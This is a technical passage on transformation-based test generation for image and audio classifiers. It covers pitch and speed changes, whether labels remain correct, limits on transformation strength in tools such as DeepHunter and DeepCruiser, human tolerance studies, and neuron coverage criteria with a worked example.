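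Some researchers set a mixing weight instead. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Data Augmentation for Environmental Sound Classification* (Salamon and Bello, 2016) combines a clip x with a background recording y as (1 − w)x + wy, choosing w at random between 0.1 and 0.5. If the two recordings have equal power, this gives signal-to-noise ratios from 19 dB down to 0 dB. Most pairs don't have equal power, so at the same w, one clip can stay clear while the background drowns out another.

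### Changing speed by resampling

The simplest way to speed up a recording is to step through its samples faster. For a speed factor α, the new signal is

$$y(t) = x(\alpha t)$$

At α = 1.1, the new samples come from positions 0, 1.1, 2.2 and so on in the seed, and the software interpolates between neighbouring samples, as it does between pixels for a rotated image. A three-second recording of 48,000 samples shrinks to 43,636 samples. Played at the same 16,000 samples a second, it lasts 3/1.1, or about 2.73, seconds.

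Each vibration of the voice also takes less time, so every frequency is multiplied by α. At α = 1.1, a 200 Hz voice moves to 220 Hz. Pitch is easier to compare in semitones, and a doubling of frequency is twelve semitones. A shift of n semitones multiplies frequency by $2^{n/12}$, so a speed factor of α shifts pitch by 12 log₂ α semitones, which is about 1.65 semitones for α = 1.1.

Resampling also shifts the formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth that distinguish vowels. Formants depend on the length of the speaker's vocal tract. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Investigation on Speaker Augmentation for Speaker Recognition* that these changes make the speech resemble a new speaker's. At 1.1 times the original speed, the speaker sounds slightly smaller and talks slightly faster.

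Resampling causes artefacts at the top of the frequency range. A recording with 16,000 samples a second can't represent frequencies above 8,000 Hz, and speeding it up by a factor of 1.1 pushes everything above 7,273 Hz past that limit. Good software filters this part out first. Without the filter, a hiss at 7,800 Hz, which should move to 8,580 Hz, folds back to 7,420 Hz. Slowing the recording to 0.9 times its original speed leaves the band above 7,200 Hz empty, much as rotating a photograph leaves its corners empty.

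### Time stretching and pitch shifting

Time stretching changes a recording's duration without changing its pitch. A common method is the phase vocoder, which cuts the recording into overlapping slices and puts them back together at a different spacing. If each slice is 1,024 samples long and a new one starts every 256 samples, the software makes the speech 1.1 times faster by placing the slices about 233 samples apart.

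Moving the slices closer together without otherwise changing them would damage the sound. A 200 Hz tone completes 3.2 cycles in 256 samples, so each slice starts 3.2 cycles after the one before. In 233 samples, the tone should advance by only 2.91 cycles, so the overlapping waves would be 0.29 of a cycle out of step and would partly cancel.

The phase vocoder corrects this one frequency band at a time. A band's phase, the point its wave has reached within a cycle, shows the fraction 0.2, and the band's position near 200 Hz shows that three whole cycles must have passed as well. Together they give the exact frequency $f_k$ in band k. The software then advances the phase $\psi_k$ by the right amount for the new spacing $H_s$, where $f_s$ is the number of samples per second:

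$$\psi_k' = \psi_k + 2\pi f_k \frac{H_s}{f_s}$$

It rebuilds each slice with the corrected phases and adds the slices together.

The vocoder adjusts each frequency band separately, so the parts of a voice drift out of alignment and the speech can sound hollow, as if the speaker were further from the microphone. It also blurs short sounds. The burst of a "t" may last 10 milliseconds, but it spreads across the whole slice, and a slice of 1,024 samples lasts 64 milliseconds at 16 kHz. Shorter slices keep bursts sharper but separate neighbouring frequencies less well.

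Pitch shifting combines time stretching and resampling. To raise a three-second recording by two semitones, the software first stretches it to 3.37 seconds, then resamples it to play 1.122 times as fast. This restores the original length and raises a 200 Hz voice to about 224.5 Hz. The result has artefacts from both steps. The formants also rise by 12% unless the software corrects for them.

| Operation on a 3-second clip | Duration | A 200 Hz voice | Formants |
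|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling at 1.1 | 2.73 s | 220 Hz | up 10% |
| Time stretching at 1.1 | 2.73 s | 200 Hz | unchanged |
| Pitch shift of +2 semitones | 3 s | 224.5 Hz | usually up 12% |

Du and colleagues say only that ChangeSpeed randomly speeds up or slows down the audio, so it may also change the pitch. If it does, a failure at 1.1 times the original speed could come from the pace, the pitch or the formants. The tester can find out which by running two more tests on the same seed, one with time stretching at 1.1 and one with a pitch shift of 1.65 semitones. Shifting a recording's pitch up and back down gives a rough check for artefacts, because it restores the pitch but not the sharpness.

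### Transcripts and command words

Whether a change to a voice changes the label depends on the task. The brain-imaging study *Task-Dependent Modulation of Medial Geniculate Body Is Behaviorally Relevant for Speech Recognition* relied on this. Participants heard sequences of syllables such as "aga" and "ake" in artificially altered voices, with pitches from 95 to 220 Hz. In one task they pressed a button to say whether the syllable had changed, and in the other whether the speaker had. The researchers chose the voice settings to imitate a change of speaker and varied syllable and speaker independently.

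As in the syllable task, pitch shifts and speed changes preserve a transcript over a wide range, because listeners are used to hearing the same words from children and adults, and from fast and slow talkers. Pitch shifts preserve the words even in languages such as Mandarin, where pitch distinguishes words, because a constant shift moves the whole pitch pattern without changing its shape. If the recogniser also reports when each word was spoken, speed changes and trimming alter those times. For example, a word that began at 2.2 seconds begins at 2.0 after a speed-up of 1.1, or at 1.7 if half a second is trimmed from the start of the original recording.

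Command-word classifiers have similar labels, but their clips are short. *Uncertainty-guided Model Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2021) uses a Google collection of 65,000 one-second recordings of 30 words. Its five altered test sets vary amplitude, pitch, background noise, duration and timing, and all keep the original word as the label.

The paper gives the maximum pitch change as 0.2 and the maximum time shift as 8, without units. If the 8 refers to columns of the 32-column spectrograms in the experiment, the maximum shift is a quarter of a second, enough to push part of a word out of the clip. For example, "forward" without its second half sounds like "four", so a prediction of "four" that is scored as an error may be correct for the shifted clip.

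### Who is speaking

A pitch shift can change the correct answer for a system that identifies speakers. Developers of such systems already use this effect to create training data, by speeding up and slowing down recordings and labeling the results as new people. *Wespeaker* does so at 0.9 and 1.1 times the original speed and gives the change in pitch as the reason. *An Investigation on Speaker Augmentation for End-to-End Speaker Extraction* (2025) uses a similar method to create "pseudo-speakers" for training systems that pick one voice out of a mixture.

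Zhou and colleagues tested how much the audio has to be altered to change the speaker label. They trained speaker recognisers on two collections, VoxCeleb1 and CN-Celeb1, and added altered copies of each speaker's recordings, labelled as new speakers. The scores are equal error rates, where lower is better. An equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the system accepts the wrong person as often as it rejects the right one.

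| Speed factors | Pitch change in semitones | VoxCeleb1 | CN-Celeb1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered copies | none | 2.46% | 11.07% |
| 0.95 and 1.05 | −0.9 and +0.8 | 2.78% | 12.17% |
| 0.90 and 1.10 | −1.8 and +1.7 | 1.76% | 10.31% |
| 0.85 and 1.18 | −2.8 and +2.9 | 1.78% | 9.59% |
| 0.80 and 1.20 | −3.9 and +3.2 | 1.82% | 9.33% |

Labelling speed-altered recordings as new speakers made the recognisers worse when the change was 5% and better when it was 10%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a 5% change leaves the voice too close to the original. The improvement doesn't seem to come from the change in pace. *Build a SRE Challenge System* (2022) compares training copies with altered speed and pitch against copies with altered speed alone, and finds no gain from altering speed alone.

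A test generator that changes the speed by 10% through resampling but keeps the same speaker label conflicts with how many developers train their systems. A recogniser trained with *Wespeaker*'s settings learns to treat the seed and the variant as different speakers, so the generator would record an error each time the recogniser did so.

That doesn't establish whether a human listener would hear a different speaker. Zhou and colleagues listened to altered recordings and noticed no distortion at factors between 0.8 and 1.2, but they measured the change of speaker with a neural network's similarity score. *Listeners form average-based representations of individual voice identities* created perceptually distinct voices from one person's recordings by shifting the pitch by 3.78 semitones and the apparent length of the vocal tract by 2.36 semitones. Resampling at 1.1 shifts both by only 1.65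 semitones, so some people may well attribute the result to the same speaker on another day. Time stretching is a safer way to test the effect of pace on speaker recognition.

### How the speaker feels

Very small changes may be enough to alter the emotion in a voice. *DAVID* (Rachman, Liuni and colleagues, 2017) presents software that makes recorded or live speech sound happy, sad or afraid. For a voice at 200 Hz, the happy setting raises the pitch by half a semitone, to about 206 Hz, and the sad setting lowers it by 0.7 of a semitone, to about 192 Hz. In an earlier experiment with the software, participants read a text aloud while hearing their own altered voices. Most didn't notice the alteration, and their ratings of their own mood shifted toward the emotion in the altered voice.

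The pitch shift is only one cause of the change in emotion. The happy setting also brightens the sound with a filter and adds a quick rise and fall in pitch at the start of each utterance, and the sad setting also darkens the sound with a filter. *Algorithmic voice transformations reveal the phonological basis of language-familiarity effects*, a later study with the same software, shifts pitch up or down by half a semitone and combines this with the other effects. Neither study shows that a half-semitone shift alone makes a neutral voice sound sad.

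A generator might still produce something close to the sad setting by chance. A slight downward pitch shift followed by a filter that dulls the voice resembles it, and DeepCruiser can apply both to the same seed because they belong to different groups. The variant's label stays correct for a speech recogniser but may be wrong for a system that flags unhappy callers. Time stretching can cause the same problem, since Rachman and colleagues note that sad voices tend to be slower and happy ones faster.

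### Which sound it is

For sounds other than speech, how far a recording can be transformed without changing its label depends on the sound. Salamon and Bello used 8,732 city recordings in ten classes, including dog barks, sirens and air conditioners. They applied time stretches by factors of 0.81 to 1.23, pitch shifts of up to 3.5 semitones, compression and background noise, with settings they believed kept each label meaningful. They then added the transformed recordings to the training data, one type of transformation at a time.

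Training with all the types of transformation together raised the network's average accuracy from 73% to 79%. Every transformation except the pitch shifts lowered accuracy for at least one class. Compression and background noise made the network worse at recognising air conditioners, which remained its weakest class at 49%. Salamon and Bello suggest that noise can mask air conditioners because their sound is a continuous hum that is often already in the background. If so, some of the noisy training clips were labelled with a sound that nobody could hear. This evidence is indirect, since accuracy can fall for other reasons.

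Noise can also add a second correct answer. A recording of a street may contain a car horn, which is one of the ten classes, so Salamon and Bello made sure their backgrounds contained none of the target sounds. An acoustic scene classifier needs a stricter rule, because its label is the place. Adding street traffic to a recording of a park may change the correct label from park to street, even though the same traffic wouldn't change the label of a dog's bark.

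Researchers disagree about how far pitch can shift before the label changes. *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026), a study of scores for judging generated audio, treats shifts of one or two semitones and stretches by a factor of 0.9 or 1.1 as ordinary variation within a class. It treats shifts of four or eight semitones as severe distortions, and says that moving the resonances by 30% or 40% in effect changes the source of the sound. Salamon and Bello's limit of 3.5 semitones falls between these two ranges of pitch shift. Both papers assume their limits without basing them on a listening test.

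Even a small pitch shift can change some music labels. Raising a recording by one semitone turns a C into a C sharp, so a tester checking a model that names notes must also raise the expected answer by one semitone. *Evaluation of CNN-based Automatic Music Tagging Models* (2020) tests models that attach descriptive tags to songs, using pitch shifts of one semitone and time stretches by a factor of about 1.41 in either direction. The tag "guitar" stays correct under both, but the stretch could make the tag "fast" wrong.

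### The noisy test sets of AudioTest

The tool in *AudioTest* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) ranks unlabelled recordings by how likely a classifier is to get them wrong, so that people can label the most useful ones first. It doesn't generate tests, but Li and colleagues did build a large collection of altered audio to see whether the ranking still works on noisy recordings. They added noise to three existing datasets with Pydub, an audio-editing library.

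| Dataset | Recordings | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Actor (emotional speech) | 1,440 | white, brown, Gaussian |
| UrbanSound (city sounds) | 8,732 | white, brown, Gaussian |
| FSD (41 kinds of sound) | 11,073 | white, brown, Gaussian, impulse, sine, triangle, sawtooth |

Brown noise is a low rumble, impulse noise consists of short loud bursts, and the last three are synthetic tones with differently shaped waves. Noise can be both white and Gaussian, because "white" describes how its energy is spread over frequencies and "Gaussian" describes how its sample values are distributed. With six classifiers per dataset, the thirteen noisy versions give 78 combinations, and the unaltered datasets add 18.

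Li and colleagues don't give a signal-to-noise ratio for any of these sets or mention a listening check. Without the ratio, another team can't reproduce the sets from the description, and readers can't tell whether the labelled sounds are still audible. Some of the noise also resembles the classes. A low rumble is much like the hum of an air conditioner, which is a class in UrbanSound. Bursts and pure tones could imitate the fireworks and flutes in FSD.

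The tool's average score for ranking misclassified recordings early was 0.776 on the unaltered sets and 0.701 on the noisy ones. A random order scores about 0.5. In the noisy sets, noise can drown out the labelled sound, but the recording still counts as misclassified if the classifier fails to name that sound. A ranking that put such recordings first would score well, but people would then spend their time trying to label sounds they couldn't hear.

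## Limits on the strength and combination of transformations

A test generator has to control how far it changes each seed. Weak changes almost always keep the label but find few failures, as happened with most of the mild changes that Saxena and colleagues tried. Strong changes produce more mismatches, but some of these occur because the change has destroyed whatever the label refers to. Li, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, call this balance a major challenge, because too drastic a change can make a picture unrecognisable and too slight a change gives a test that hardly differs from the seed.

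Generators need a rule for the whole chain of transformations as well as a limit on each step, because a coverage-guided search keeps some of its variants and transforms them again. Six rotations of 30 degrees, each within the usual range, turn a 6 into a 9. Four zooms by 1.5, the mildest factor that Tian and colleagues use, leave about 4% of a photograph's area in the frame.

### One affine step and a pixel test

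DeepHunter allows at most one affine transformation per chain. It can change brightness and contrast or add blur and noise any number of times, provided that the result passes a test on its pixels. At each step, DeepHunter picks an allowed operation at random, picks a parameter, applies the operation, and discards the result if it fails the test.

The test compares the variant s′ with a reference image s, which is the seed at first. It uses two measures. $L_0$ is the number of pixels that differ between the two images, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change in any single pixel. The variant passes if

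$$\begin{cases} L_\infty(s,s') \le 255 & \text{when } L_0(s,s') < \alpha \cdot size(s) \\ L_\infty(s,s') < \beta \cdot 255 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here size(s) is the number of pixels, and α and β are fractions between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses. They are unrelated to the contrast and brightness parameters of the same names. No pixel can change by more than 255, so the first line always holds. The rule therefore allows a few pixels to change by any amount, but if many pixels change, each may change only a little.

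For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 chosen for illustration, the limit on strength applies when at least 79 pixels change. No pixel may then change by 51 or more. The last two rows of the table use a 1 drawn as an upright white stroke, 2 pixels wide and 20 long.

| Change | Pixels changed | Largest change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 25-pixel patch turns from black to white | 25 | 255 | passes |
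| The whole picture becomes 40 brighter | nearly all | 40 | passes |
| The whole picture becomes 60 brighter | nearly all | 60 | fails |
| A 5 × 5 median filter deletes the 1 | 40 | 255 | passes |
| A 3 × 3 averaging filter blurs the 1 | 88 | 142 | fails |

The 25-pixel patch is big enough to change a digit. A white bar 2 pixels thick and 12 long covers only 24 pixels, and joined to the top of a 1 it makes a 7. The median filter erases the 1 and leaves a black square, which also passes the test. Yet the test rejects the slightly blurred 1 and the picture brightened by 60, although a person could easily read both.

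Lowering α helps only partly. At α = 0.02, the limit on strength applies to changes of 16 or more pixels, so the test rejects both the 25-pixel patch and the deleted 1. A bar 2 pixels thick and 7 pixels long covers only 14 pixels, so it still passes, and it may be enough to close the top of a handwritten 4 and make it a 9.

Lowering β has a similar weakness on photographs. In the earlier example, raising the brightness by 30 made a white truck disappear against a bright sky. No pixel changed by more than 30, so the picture passes at β = 0.2. The test measures how much the pixel values change, but whether someone can still see the truck depends on its contrast with the sky.

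The test limits the total change over a chain of transformations because it compares each variant with the reference image, not the previous variant. If one step brightens the seed by 40 and the next by another 20, the second variant is 60 brighter than the reference and fails.

This comparison does not work for affine transformations. Moving the 1 two pixels sideways turns 40 white pixels black and 40 black pixels white. Because 80 pixels change by 255, the test would reject the shifted image even though it still clearly shows a 1. DeepHunter therefore resets the reference image after the affine step and compares later variants with the transformed image.

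Implementers have to decide what the new reference contains. Suppose a chain brightens the seed by 40, rotates it by ten degrees, and brightens it by 40 again. If the new reference is a copy of the rotated variant, the test measures only the second 40 and the chain passes, although the picture is now 80 brighter than the seed. If the reference is instead the original seed rotated by ten degrees, the test measures the full 80 and rejects the result.

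The pixel test does not limit the affine step. For that step, DeepHunter relies on the parameter range and assumes that a single affine transformation within it is safe. The one-step rule prevents repeated rotations from adding up, but it also excludes some mild combinations, such as a five-degree rotation followed by a one-pixel shift, even though a real camera can easily be both tilted and off-centre.

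### One change each of volume, speed and clearness

DeepCruiser can't use a similar test for speech. Speeding up a recording by 10% puts its samples out of line with the seed's, so nearly all of them differ. Du and colleagues instead allow each chain at most one operator from each of the volume, speed and clearness groups.

They write the rule as a condition on the next operator t. Let T be the set of operators already in the chain, and S one of the three groups. DeepCruiser may apply t, which must come from S or from the "unaffected" group (compression and trimming), if

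$$(\{t\} \cup S) \cap T = \emptyset$$

The chain must not already contain t or any other operator from S. If no operator meets this condition, DeepCruiser stops transforming that recording.

A chain might lower the volume, then speed up the recording, then add white noise. When DeepCruiser checks the speed change, T contains only the volume change, which isn't in the speed group, so DeepCruiser allows the speed change. It also allows the noise, because the chain hasn't yet used a transformation from the clearness group.

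DeepCruiser's rule against combining transformations from the same group forbids a pitch shift followed by a speed change, because both are in the speed group. Grouping them makes sense because, if the speed change works by resampling, an upward pitch shift of 2 semitones and a speed-up by a factor of 1.1 together raise the voice by about 3.65 semitones. But the rule also forbids lowering the volume slightly and then applying a mild high-pass filter, because both are in the volume group.

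The formula is slightly stricter than the verbal rule. Once a chain has used all three groups, no unused S remains, so the formula also blocks trimming and compression, which the verbal rule would allow. DeepCruiser could still apply them earlier in the chain. The nine operators give 143 permitted combinations, ignoring order and parameters.

The rule limits chains to five steps, but it does not guarantee that people can still understand the result. Du and colleagues describe the rule as a best effort to preserve the text. They assume that each step is harmless on its own and that steps from different groups stay harmless when combined.

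The permitted chain above shows how the second assumption can fail. A noise operator with a fixed noise level might give a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB on the seed, at which speech is easy to understand. If the chain has already lowered the volume by 20 dB, the same noise gives a ratio of 0 dB.

The order of the transformations also matters. If the noise is added first, the volume change lowers speech and noise together, and the speech-to-noise ratio stays at 20 dB. DeepCruiser's rule treats both orders alike. A tester could avoid the problem by setting the noise level relative to the speech level at that point in the chain, or by measuring the final ratio and discarding variants below a limit.

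### Excluding affine transformations

Li and colleagues avoid affine transformations because these may make images unrecognisable. Their generator changes only contrast, blur and brightness, and only in selected areas of an image. This many-objective generator searches for variants that raise three coverage criteria at once. The criteria can conflict, since an input that pushes a neuron to an extreme value doesn't exercise that neuron's normal range.

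The generator encodes each variant as a list of numbers that specifies which areas to change, which operation to apply to each, and how strongly. For a picture with three areas, the list might be (1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 2, 3, 4). The first three numbers select areas one and three. The next three assign an operation to each area, with 2 for brightness and 0 for contrast. The last three give the strengths. Area one therefore gets brightness at level 2, and area three gets contrast at level 4. The operation and strength listed for area two have no effect because that area isn't selected.

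After each change, the generator applies the same kind of pixel test as DeepHunter, and it continues only while the variant passes and coverage rises. The lenient first line of that test matters much more when the changes are confined to small areas. Suppose the tester divides an MNIST digit into 16 squares of 7 × 7 pixels and again sets α = 0.1. One square has 49 pixels, fewer than the 79 at which the limit on strength begins, so the generator may turn the whole square white. If it changes every pixel in two squares, it has changed 98 pixels and the limit applies.

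Restricting a transformation to a small area doesn't guarantee a milder change. A white square of 49 pixels can cover the part of a digit that distinguishes a 3 from an 8, and real lighting is unlikely to produce such a sharp-edged bright square. Li and colleagues report that their improved search raised coverage by about 12% on a large network, VGG16, and by about 40% on the small LeNet networks. Coverage measures the network's internal activity, not whether the digits stayed readable.

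Leaving out affine transformations guarantees that nothing leaves the frame and that objects keep their positions, but it also prevents the tester from finding failures caused by tilt, zoom or displacement. Engstrom and colleagues found many such failures using rotations and shifts.

### Testing combinations on a grid

A tester can measure how a model performs on combinations of transformations instead of forbidding them. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) gives each operation a severity from 0 to 5, where 0 leaves the input unchanged. The user chooses the operations and defines what each level means. Each test applies one combination of levels, such as contrast 2, zoom 4 and blur 2, to a collection of labelled inputs, and its score is the share of inputs that the model gets right.

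The number of tests grows quickly. Three operations with six levels each give 216 combinations:

| Operations in use | Combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 15 |
| Two | 75 |
| Three | 125 |

TestifAI runs the 91 tests with at most two operations and predicts the results of the other 125. It makes these predictions with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained on the results of the 91 tests. TestifAI uses a trained model because operations often interact. If they acted independently, multiplying the accuracies under each operation would be enough. For example, if the model under test got 90% right under zoom, 80% under contrast and 70% under blur, the prediction for all three would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

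Arif and colleagues checked the predictions on four image tasks and one language task by running every combination. Over 90% of the predicted scores were within 0.1 of the measured ones, though this includes tests used to train the random forest. A harder check used only the 27 combinations with all three operations at level 3 or above, none of which were in the training data. For these, the error in the average score was at most 0.109. The method needed 58% to 83% fewer model runs than testing every combination, depending on the task.

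These results support the method as a way to estimate accuracy, but TestifAI does not check whether the labels are still correct after the transformations. Arif and colleagues leave that to the experts who choose the operations and levels. A low score for a combination may therefore mean that the model is fragile, or that nobody could recognise the transformed images.

Their driving-scene task shows why this matters. Its strongest levels, taken from Tian and colleagues' ranges, are a contrast factor of 3.0 and a brightness increase of 100. Alone, the contrast change turns pixels with values of 85 or more white, and the brightness change turns those of 155 or more white. If contrast is applied first, a pixel of value v becomes 3v + 100, so every pixel of 52 or more turns white. If brightness is applied first, the pixel becomes 3(v + 100), which is at least 300 and therefore above the maximum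 of 255, so the whole picture turns white.

A grid of severity levels doesn't record the order of the transformations. Arif and colleagues note that three transformations give 916 tests if order matters, but their experiments use the 216 combinations counted without regard to order. A tester who adopts the method should apply the transformations in one fixed order and report it.

TestifAI offers a way to filter out damaged pictures, using the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). KID compares a set of altered pictures with a set of unaltered ones, using features that a neural network extracts. A lower value means the two sets are more alike. TestifAI can predict KID for untested combinations in the same way it predicts accuracy, and the user can exclude combinations whose KID is above a chosen value.

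On the driving scenes, KID was more informative than the sum of the severity levels. Two combinations had levels that summed to 10, but one had a KID of about 0.044 and looked valid to Arif and colleagues, while the other had a KID of 0.088 and did not. They judged by eye that KID values up to roughly 0.06 were generally fine.

On CIFAR-10, KID sometimes didn't reflect how easily people could identify a picture. People could identify some pictures but not others with the same KID, and some pictures with a higher KID were easier to identify than others with a lower one. This can happen because KID describes a whole set of pictures, and the same change can make one picture unrecognizable and leave another clear. Testers can use KID to choose which combinations of transformations to inspect, but not to confirm the label of a particular variant.

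### Measuring what people tolerate

The limits so far come from researchers' judgement or from measurements on pixels and features. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) instead sets limits by asking people. Its principle is that if a change does not affect a human's decision about an image, it should not affect the model's either.

They first needed a scale for the size of a change that works across pictures, because the same parameter can have opposite effects. Brightening a dark picture makes objects easier to see, while brightening a pale one makes them harder to see. Their scale uses Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original picture's visual information survives. They define the visual change as

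$$\Delta_v = 1 - VIF$$

and set it to 0 if VIF exceeds 1, which indicates an improvement, or if a separate measure finds the change invisible. A value of 0 means no visible loss and 1 means that nothing useful is left.

About 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked at pictures for 200 milliseconds each and answered "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each of eight transformations, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures and collected five answers per picture, or 80,000 in total. They repeated the experiment with four of the transformations on CIFAR-10.

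To find a limit, they sorted the pairs by $\Delta_v$, divided them into intervals, and smoothed the results. They then used a statistical test to find where accuracy dropped significantly below accuracy on the original pictures. They also calculated a second limit, where people's answers on the altered pictures stopped matching those on the originals.

| Transformation | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: same answer | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: same answer |
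|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not tested | not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RGB (colour) | 0.82 | 0.67 | not tested | not tested |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested | not tested |

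Most of these limits are high. People could still identify cars after losing most of the visual information that VIF measures, so a generator that allows only barely visible changes leaves a large range untested. The limits also depend on the images. JPEG compression has a limit of 0.94 on ImageNet but only 0.60 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, and Hu and colleagues warn against reusing limits for a different kind of image.

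The exact values are less certain than two decimal places suggest. For brightness, the paper's running text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead of 0.87 for both. The "same answer" limit for contrast on ImageNet, 0.28, is also hard to reconcile with accuracy that holds up until 0.77. However, Hu and colleagues tested the stability of their curves by refitting them to two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, and found no significant difference.

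The experiment shows only that people as a group did not do measurably worse within the limit. A small drop could go unnoticed. For example, if an interval held 250 answers and people were right 95% of the time on the originals, a fall to 93% would not be significant. An average can also hide individual pictures that became unreadable, so the limit doesn't guarantee that every variant keeps its label.

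The limits also depend on the task. Someone with more than 200 milliseconds to look might recognise cars in worse pictures, which would make the limits too strict. But the same limits could be far too loose for a model that has to name a car's make, which is harder than deciding whether a picture shows a car. A blur that leaves a car recognisable may hide its make.

Some of the same researchers asked a harder question in a follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which had 7,718 participants sort pictures into 16 categories. The study tested 14 kinds of alteration and collected about 70,000 answers on altered pictures and 50,000 on originals. Human accuracy fell slowly at first, then much faster after a turning point. For uniform noise, which draws every value in a range with equal probability,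 the turning point was at a $\Delta_v$ of about 0.8.

The turning point is a practical place for testers to stop, because a mismatch beyond it is much weaker evidence of a model error. Some models remained accurate under stronger transformations than people did. With Gaussian noise, the three best of the 21 models exceeded human accuracy above about 0.85. Inputs past the human limit can therefore still contain information about the label.

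Shen and colleagues also show that fixed severity levels can miss part of the useful range. ImageNet-C, a standard collection of altered photographs, uses five preset strengths for each alteration. Its Gaussian noise images covered only 44% of the visual-change scale, and almost none fell below 0.5. A tester relying on those presets would miss most of the mild noise, where people have little trouble and a model's failures are easiest to interpret.

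Measuring people's accuracy takes a long time, but some results can be shared between transformations. Accuracy followed statistically similar curves across four kinds of noise, and likewise across five kinds of blur, so Shen and colleagues suggest reusing human data within each group. They estimate that testing whether people can tell two alterations apart takes about five minutes of viewing time, compared with more than five hours for a full experiment.

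A generator could use these limits in place of DeepHunter's pixel test by calculating $\Delta_v$ between each variant and its seed. That would work best for a single change in brightness, blur or noise. For a chain, the tester would have to assume that a given $\Delta_v$ is equally tolerable whatever mixture of changes produced it, but both studies measured people's responses to one transformation at a time. $\Delta_v$ also can't be used for rotation, zoom or translation, because VIF does not apply to geometric changes, and neither experiment provides a comparable limit for them.

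## Coverage-guided choice of transformations for image classifiers

Even with limits on transformations, there are far too many variants to run them all. Eight operations with ten settings each give 80 variants of every seed after one step and up to 6,400 after two. A coverage-guided search applies further transformations only to variants that exercise something new inside the network. The coverage criterion defines what counts as new.

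### Neuron-level criteria

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input. It is a coarse measure because it treats an output just over t the same as one ten times as large, and counts each neuron at most once.

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer criteria, most of which compare a neuron's output with its outputs during training. They run the training data through the finished network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output, $low_n$ and $high_n$. For k-multisection coverage, they divide this range into k equal sections, $S_1^n$ to $S_k^n$, and calculate the share of all sections that the test set T reaches:

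$$KMNCov(T,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{S_i^n : out(n,x) \in S_i^n \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{k \times |N|}$$

Ma and colleagues used k = 1,000 and k = 10,000. Because an input can reach only one section per neuron, a test set T can cover at most |T|/k of the sections. With k = 10,000, their 5,000 ImageNet pictures could cover at most 50% of the sections, and actually covered 13.5% in the VGG-19 network and 22.8% in ResNet-50. A k-multisection coverage figure therefore means little without k and the number of inputs.

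Boundary coverage looks outside the training range. Let U be the set of neurons that at least one test input pushes above $high_n$, and L the set that at least one pushes below $low_n$. Strong activation coverage uses only the upper side:

$$NBCov(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2|N|} \qquad SNACov(T) = \frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

Full boundary coverage is often impossible. Many networks replace negative outputs with zero, so a neuron that already gave zero in training can't go lower.

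Ordinary test images sometimes push neurons outside their training range too. The 10,000 MNIST test images reached 9.1% boundary coverage on LeNet-4, a small digit classifier with 148 neurons. When Ma and colleagues widened each neuron's range by one standard deviation on both sides, coverage fell to 0.3%.

Top-k coverage compares neurons within a layer. If $top_k(x,i)$ is the set of the k neurons with the largest outputs in layer i for input x, the criterion is the share of neurons that have been in such a set at least once:

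$$TKNCov(T,k) = \frac{|\bigcup_{x \in T} \bigcup_{i} top_k(x,i)|}{|N|}$$

Here k is a number of neurons, usually 1, 2 or 3. DeepHunter adds bottom-k coverage, which counts neurons that have been among the k least active.

Ma and colleagues also count patterns, which are distinct combinations of the k most active neurons from every layer. This criterion is little use for guiding a search on large networks, because almost any new picture would add a pattern. Their 5,000 ImageNet pictures produced 4,999 different patterns even with k = 1. DeepHunter doesn't use this criterion.

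### A worked example with three neurons

Suppose a layer has three neurons, A, B and C, whose outputs each ranged from 0 to 1 in training. The tester sets the activation threshold at t = 0.5 and divides each range into k = 4 sections, which makes 12 sections in all. Each row of the table shows the combined coverage of its own input and all the inputs above it.

| Input | A | B | C | Neuron | k-multisection | Boundary | Strong activation | Top-1 |
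|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 3/12 | 0/6 | 0/3 | 1/3 |
| Seed 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 0/6 | 0/3 | 1/3 |
| Seed 1, rotated | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 6/12 | 0/6 | 0/3 | 1/3 |
| Seed 1, brightened | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1/3 | 6/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Seed 1, darkened | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1/3 | 7/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The two seeds activate only neuron A, so neuron coverage is 1/3. They reach two sections of A, two of B and one of C, so k-multisection coverage is 5/12. The rotated picture also activates only A, so neuron coverage stays at 1/3. But it produces an output of 0.1 at C, which falls in a section that neither seed reached, so k-multisection coverage rises to 6/12. A search guided by k-multisection coverage would keep the rotated picture, and one guided by neuron coverage would discard it.

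The brightened picture pushes neuron A above its training range, so it raises only boundary coverage and strong activation coverage. The darkened picture makes C the most active neuron for the first time and reaches a new section of A's training range.

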